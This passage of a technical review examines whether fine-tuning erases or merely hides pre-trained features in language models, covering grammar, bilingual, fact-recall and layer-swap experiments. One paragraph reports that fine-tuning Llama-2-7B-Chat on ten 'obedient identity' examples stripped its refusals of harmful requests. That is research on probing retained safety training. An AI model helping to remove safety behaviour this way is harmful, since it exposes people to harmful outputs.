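Starting from X, the full grammar produces eight strings, including *abba*, *cdba* and *abdc*, while the kept rules produce only *abba*. Each pair comes from only one symbol, so *cd* always stands for A. Fine-tuning on the kept rules trains a model not to write *cd*, but the model could still recognise *cd* as an A and predict that a B, spelled *ba*, comes next.

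The main experiments used sequences of 16 tokens, with four levels of rules, 24 symbols at each level and 6, 8 or 10 rules per symbol. With six rules per symbol, deleting half of them cuts the number of possible sequences from about 11 trillion to 344 million. Fine-tuning used the same next-token loss as pre-training, with no explicit penalty for using a deleted rule.

To measure behaviour, Luo and colleagues had the model write 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint, parsed them with the full grammar and counted how often they used deleted rules. To measure representations, they took a sequence $x$ built from kept rules and respelled one of its hidden symbols with a deleted rule, giving $Rx$. They then computed

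$$q^R = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(Rx)\big]$$

where $\hat h$ is the standardised hidden state from which the model predicts the last token, and $d$ is its number of dimensions. In the toy grammar, this would compare the hidden state after *abb* with the one after *cdb*. If the model treats *ab* and *cd* as the same symbol, $q^R$ is close to 1. Replacing A with a different symbol gives a baseline for hidden states that differ in meaning.

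To test whether the model could still use what it recognised, they also measured its loss on sequences where the last token followed from kept rules but the rest of the context was full of deleted rules.

The rate at which the models wrote deleted rules quickly fell from one half to almost zero at every level, starting with the lowest. But $q^R$ stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more steps, and the models continued to predict almost optimally after contexts full of deleted rules. Both measures eventually worsened at about the same time. Until then, the old features were intact and the later layers still used them, although this could not be seen in what the models wrote.

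### Steady pressure and accumulated noise

Luo and colleagues explain the two timescales by the way the weights move. Because Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, each one moves a weight by about the learning rate $\eta$. If the gradient for a weight keeps pointing the same way, the weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the sign varies at random, most steps cancel and the weight moves only about $\eta\sqrt t$. The time needed to move a distance $\delta$ is therefore

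$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{\delta}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \left(\frac{\delta}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Tripling the learning rate $\eta$ should make steady change three times faster and change driven by noise nine times faster. Runs at three learning rates showed both patterns: the models stopped writing the deleted rules after a time proportional to $1/\eta$, and lost their representations of those rules after a time proportional to $1/\eta^2$. On this account, the loss steadily discourages writing the deleted rules but, on average, neither protects nor damages the features that recognise them, which decay because random differences between training batches accumulate in the weights.

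In a second test, the team dropped any wrong token from the loss once its score was more than 8 units below the highest, so that training stopped pushing it down. The rate of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed along the same curve as before.

The theory is less complete for the fast stage. With six rules per symbol, a lowest-level token has about six possible successors, each with probability 1/6. Deleting three of them raises the probability of each remaining successor to 1/3. Deleting higher-level rules changes the probability of any single token less, with the change shrinking roughly as $m_{\text{keep}}^{-\ell/2}$, where $\ell$ is the level and $m_{\text{keep}}$ the number of rules kept. With three rules kept, suppression should take 5.2 times as long at level 4 as at level 1. The measurements match this prediction, but the team acknowledges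 that the derivation assumes fixed features and holds only for the lowest level.

Two changes to the training affected only the slow stage. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, moves them away from their pre-trained values in roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. When this was faster than the natural drift, the representations disappeared sooner. Pulling the weights back towards their pre-trained values made the representations last longer, and a strong enough pull kept a linear probe's accuracy close to 100% for the whole run. Neither change affected how quickly the models stopped using the deleted rules in their output, so in this grammar the drift can't cause the early change in behaviour.

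For ordinary SFT, weight decay is probably too slow to matter. At the learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ used for OLMo 2 7B, a decay of 0.1 alone would take about 500,000 steps to shrink a weight to 37% of its original size.

### When recovery fails although the features survive

Quick recovery is good evidence that an ability survived, but slow recovery is weak evidence that it didn't. Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning and trained them on the full grammar again. If they started before the representations decayed, the models relearned the three higher levels of rules faster than a new model could learn them. But relearning was already slowing down while the linear probe still scored near 100%. Continued fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less likely, and retraining had to reverse that. (This test used a single seed.)

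Prompting with old text didn't restore the behaviour either. When the first half of a sequence contained deleted rules, the models usually identified its top symbol correctly but then wrote the second half with kept rules. A researcher who tried only these prompts could easily conclude that fine-tuning had erased the deleted rules.

### From the grammar to natural language

The team also pre-trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100. To check whether it still represented French, the team compared its hidden states for French sentences with those for the same sentences with most of their tokens shuffled. The more similar the hidden states are, the less the model distinguishes coherent sentences from shuffled ones. The similarity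 rose sharply only after about step 100, when the model also began to lose the ability to use French context to predict English.

At step 100, the model could relearn French almost immediately. From step 1,000 on, it took almost as long as a model that had seen only English. Fine-tuning on French alone, or using English and Turkish, gave similar results.

The interval between the two stages is much shorter here than in the grammar, which is less reassuring for SFT. The learning rate here was 6 × 10⁻⁵, so if the $1/\eta^2$ rule carried over, representations would start to decay after about 900 steps at OLMo 2 7B's learning rate. Many SFT runs last longer than that. This extrapolation is rough because larger models may drift more slowly and instruction data are much more varied than text in one language.

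There is little evidence from released models. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use a single style of indentation or string formatting, and found similar timescales only "in limited cases". All these experiments also used training data that was narrower than the original training data but didn't conflict with it. When the team replaced some of the grammar's rules with new ones, they measured how the models adapted to the new rules but not how long the old features lasted.

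### A common shift that hides old facts

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues found that a model can partly recover facts it seemed to have forgotten during fine-tuning. They pre-trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B. Each set drew its answers from a different half of the possible cities, employers and so on. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers came from B's half. Recall of B stayed mostly intact. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. The model never saw set A again, so it must have still stored the recovered facts when recall collapsed.

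The explanation starts from the fact that all questions about, say, home towns look alike. An update that helps with one person therefore moves the hidden states for everyone. In a simplified model, if $\alpha$ is the share of the input that all the facts have in common and $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient for the new facts, every old hidden state $h_a$ moves at nearly the same rate:

$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

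This is the offset from the four-input example. A newly trained probe can correct for it, but the existing output matrix can't. Suppose the model scores Boston at 9 and Oslo at 5 for someone from Boston. If the offset adds 6 to the score of every city in Oslo's half, Oslo scores 11 and overtakes Boston, although Boston still has the highest score in its own half.

The shift shrinks because the model normalises its hidden states to a fixed length. A large common shift leaves little of that length for the differences between people. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift makes them harder to tell apart, and training reverses it.

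To test this in the transformer, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in output scores from each old fact's scores. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. When they kept only the average change, it produced a collapse and recovery.

They also tracked real facts that OLMo 2 1B knew before fine-tuning. Recall of these facts fell whether they trained the model on invented people or on real products, but it recovered only with the invented people, whose names give no clue to the answers. A product's name hints at its manufacturer, so the shift remains useful and there is less pressure during training to reverse it. They then removed the strongest singular direction from the update to each weight matrix. This largely eliminated the collapse in the model trained on invented people and restored most of the lost facts in the model trained on products. Removing a random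 direction of the same size had no effect.

This is good causal evidence that a shift shared by many inputs can hide facts without displacing them, though it comes from only one released model. The large mean shift that Zhao and colleagues found near OLMo 2's output could therefore cause forgetting even if all the old features survived. The slow decline may have more than one cause. In the simplified model, each old fact drifts towards the answers of the new facts most similar to it, whereas the grammar experiments suggest that random noise is responsible.

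### Bringing back lost abilities in larger models

How much a recovery proves depends on what researchers add to the model to produce it. Kotha and colleagues restored abilities by rewording prompts, without changing the weights, so those abilities had probably survived in the weights. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying capabilities. They found that it usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and that a few gradient steps on a relevant task can revive them.

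Zheng and colleagues pre-trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. At each checkpoint, they retrained a copy of the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The copy from step 150 recovered to almost 100% accuracy, and the copy from the end of training recovered to 96%. The retraining data didn't contain the tested facts, so the model must have kept nearly all of them. But half of the old questions is a lot of retraining data, so the result doesn't show that the facts were easy to recover.

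Their test on a released chat model needed far less data but is harder to interpret. They first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it an unconditionally obedient identity, which lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it to refuse ten harmful requests then raised the rate to about 99%. They conclude that the safety training had survived. But refusing is simple, and ten examples might teach it to a model that never had safety training. Running the same test on a base model would show how much of the recovery depended on earlier training.

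In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), Jiang, Jiang and colleagues changed the hidden states directly. They used prompts with worked examples to find the ten attention heads that contribute most to a task, and added up those heads' average outputs to get a "function vector". They then fine-tuned chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on sequences of new tasks.

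Adding the original model's function vector to a fine-tuned model's hidden states raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, by 7.3 points on average in one setting. In another, subtracting the vector for the most recent training task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. The first result is more direct evidence for preservation than CKA can provide, because the later layers still responded usefully to the original vector, which complete displacement or a large rotation should have made useless. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because Jiang and colleagues tried five layers and reported the best result.

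Their results also show that prompting doesn't always help. After Llama-2-7B-Chat learned a sequence of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without worked examples in the prompt. With five examples, it fell from 59.0 to 24.2, which is about chance. A researcher who tested only with the five-example prompt would greatly overestimate the loss.

### Restoring the most changed weights

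In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama models to answer factual questions without reference material. They sorted the training facts by how often the base model could already complete them. Models trained on 1,920 examples were up to 14 points less accurate than models trained on 240, and training on facts the base model didn't know lowered accuracy the most.

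They then returned the most changed weights to their pre-trained values. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy on topics like those in training, after fine-tuning on 1,920 examples.

| Weights restored | Trained on facts the base model never completed | Trained on facts it completed 25–50% of the time | Trained on facts it completed over 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0 | 58.8 | 55.2 |
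| 10% | 52.1 | 61.7 | 58.2 |
| 20% | 54.8 | 62.2 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 55.4 | 60.0 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates don't improve the model's knowledge, because the 20% of weights that changed most account for about 92% of the total change. But they rank weights by rate of change, which seems to mean change relative to a weight's original size. Weights that started near zero would then dominate the total even if every weight moved equally far. Their figures fit this pattern closely. The top 5% of weights account for 82% of the total change, the top 10% for 87% and the top 20% for 92%, so each doubling adds about 5 points. Restoring 20% of the weights may therefore have undone only about 20% of the update in absolute terms.

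The large, 10-point improvement shows that part of the update was harmful. It is weaker evidence that the fine-tuned weights still contained the facts, because restoring a fifth of the weights could also put lost information back. The drop to about 1% is also weak evidence of lost knowledge, because the base model knew many of these facts and restoring more weights brings the fine-tuned model closer to it. More likely, that mixture of old and new weights could no longer produce an answer in the required form.

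### Swapping blocks of layers

Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models. In OLMo2-13B, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They take this as evidence of an inverted U, in which the middle layers are the safest to replace.

These differences are too small to establish that shape. If a swap changed 5% of the answers at random, from right to wrong or wrong to right, the score would typically move by about 0.002 on MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, or 0.007 on a sample of 1,000. The paper gives neither the number of questions nor an error estimate for the swaps.

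The lack of any large effect is more informative. A transplanted block receives hidden states from the other model's layers and has to produce hidden states that the later layers can use. If SFT had rotated or replaced many important features, swapping a fifth of the layers should have badly damaged performance. This suggests that the two models still use largely compatible representations, at least for multiple-choice questions. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small effects to limited differences between the models.

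### Training only the middle layers

They next divided the OLMo 2 models into five equal segments and applied LoRA to some of the segments, a method they call Mid-Block Efficient Tuning. A code such as 01000 means they trained only the second segment.

| Model | Best setting reported | GSM8K score | Score with all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 01000 | 0.375 | 0.28 |
| OLMo2-13B | 01110 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
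| OLMo2-32B | 01100 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Only the 7B result is clearly larger than sampling error. Even with all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, a gap of 0.03 could easily arise by chance. The best setting also differs between models, and picking the highest of several scores exaggerates the benefit.

The low absolute scores are a bigger problem. Ai2 reports 78.8% on GSM8K for the 32B base model, but here the same model scores about 30% after fine-tuning and does worse than the 7B model. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have destroyed more than half of its mathematical ability, so the prompt, answer format or scoring probably explains much of the difference. If so, the comparison between segments could partly reflect how well each version learned the expected format.

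It is also unclear which layers worked best. The main text calls 10000 the bottom segment and 00001 the top, but it calls 01000 "upper-middle", which is correct only when counting from the other end. An appendix calls 10000 the top and 00001 the tail. Depending on the direction, the best segment of the 7B model lies either 20–40% or 60–80% of the way up. A separate test on ToxiGen does support the middle layers. With OLMo2-13B divided into ten segments, accuracy peaked at 0.477 in the fifth and fell to 0.382 in the tenth, which the paper identifies as closest to the output. However, the best layers for learning a new task aren't necessarily the ones where old features survive.

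For evidence of survival, Zhao and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, in OLMo2-13B. Lower values mean better predictions.

| Segments trained | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.53 | 13.58 |
| All (11111) | 14.70 | 13.76 |
| 10000 | 14.61 | 13.63 |
| 00001 | 14.65 | 13.72 |
| 00110 | 14.54 | 13.60 |

They conclude that training the middle layers preserves pre-trained knowledge. But even training every layer raised perplexity by only about 1%, so there was very little forgetting to prevent. The instructions and conversations in IFEval and MT-Bench are also a poor sample of pre-training text. WikiText, which they used elsewhere in the study, and questions about facts the base model knew would have been better tests. They also tested 00110 instead of 01110, which scored best on GSM8K for this model. They give no task score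 for 00110, so its low perplexity could mean that it learned less.

The paper contradicts itself about the top layers, claiming both that SFT overwrites old features there and that it displaces nothing. The swaps and the perplexities fit the second claim better. If forgetting happened mainly in the top layers, training 00001 alone should have done much more harm than training 10000 alone, but the difference on IFEval was only 0.04.

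When Zheng and colleagues froze the input embeddings and the bottom seven layers, accuracy on the old questions after the model learned the new ones rose from 11% to 44%. In their model, then, much of the forgetting depended on changes that began in the lower layers.
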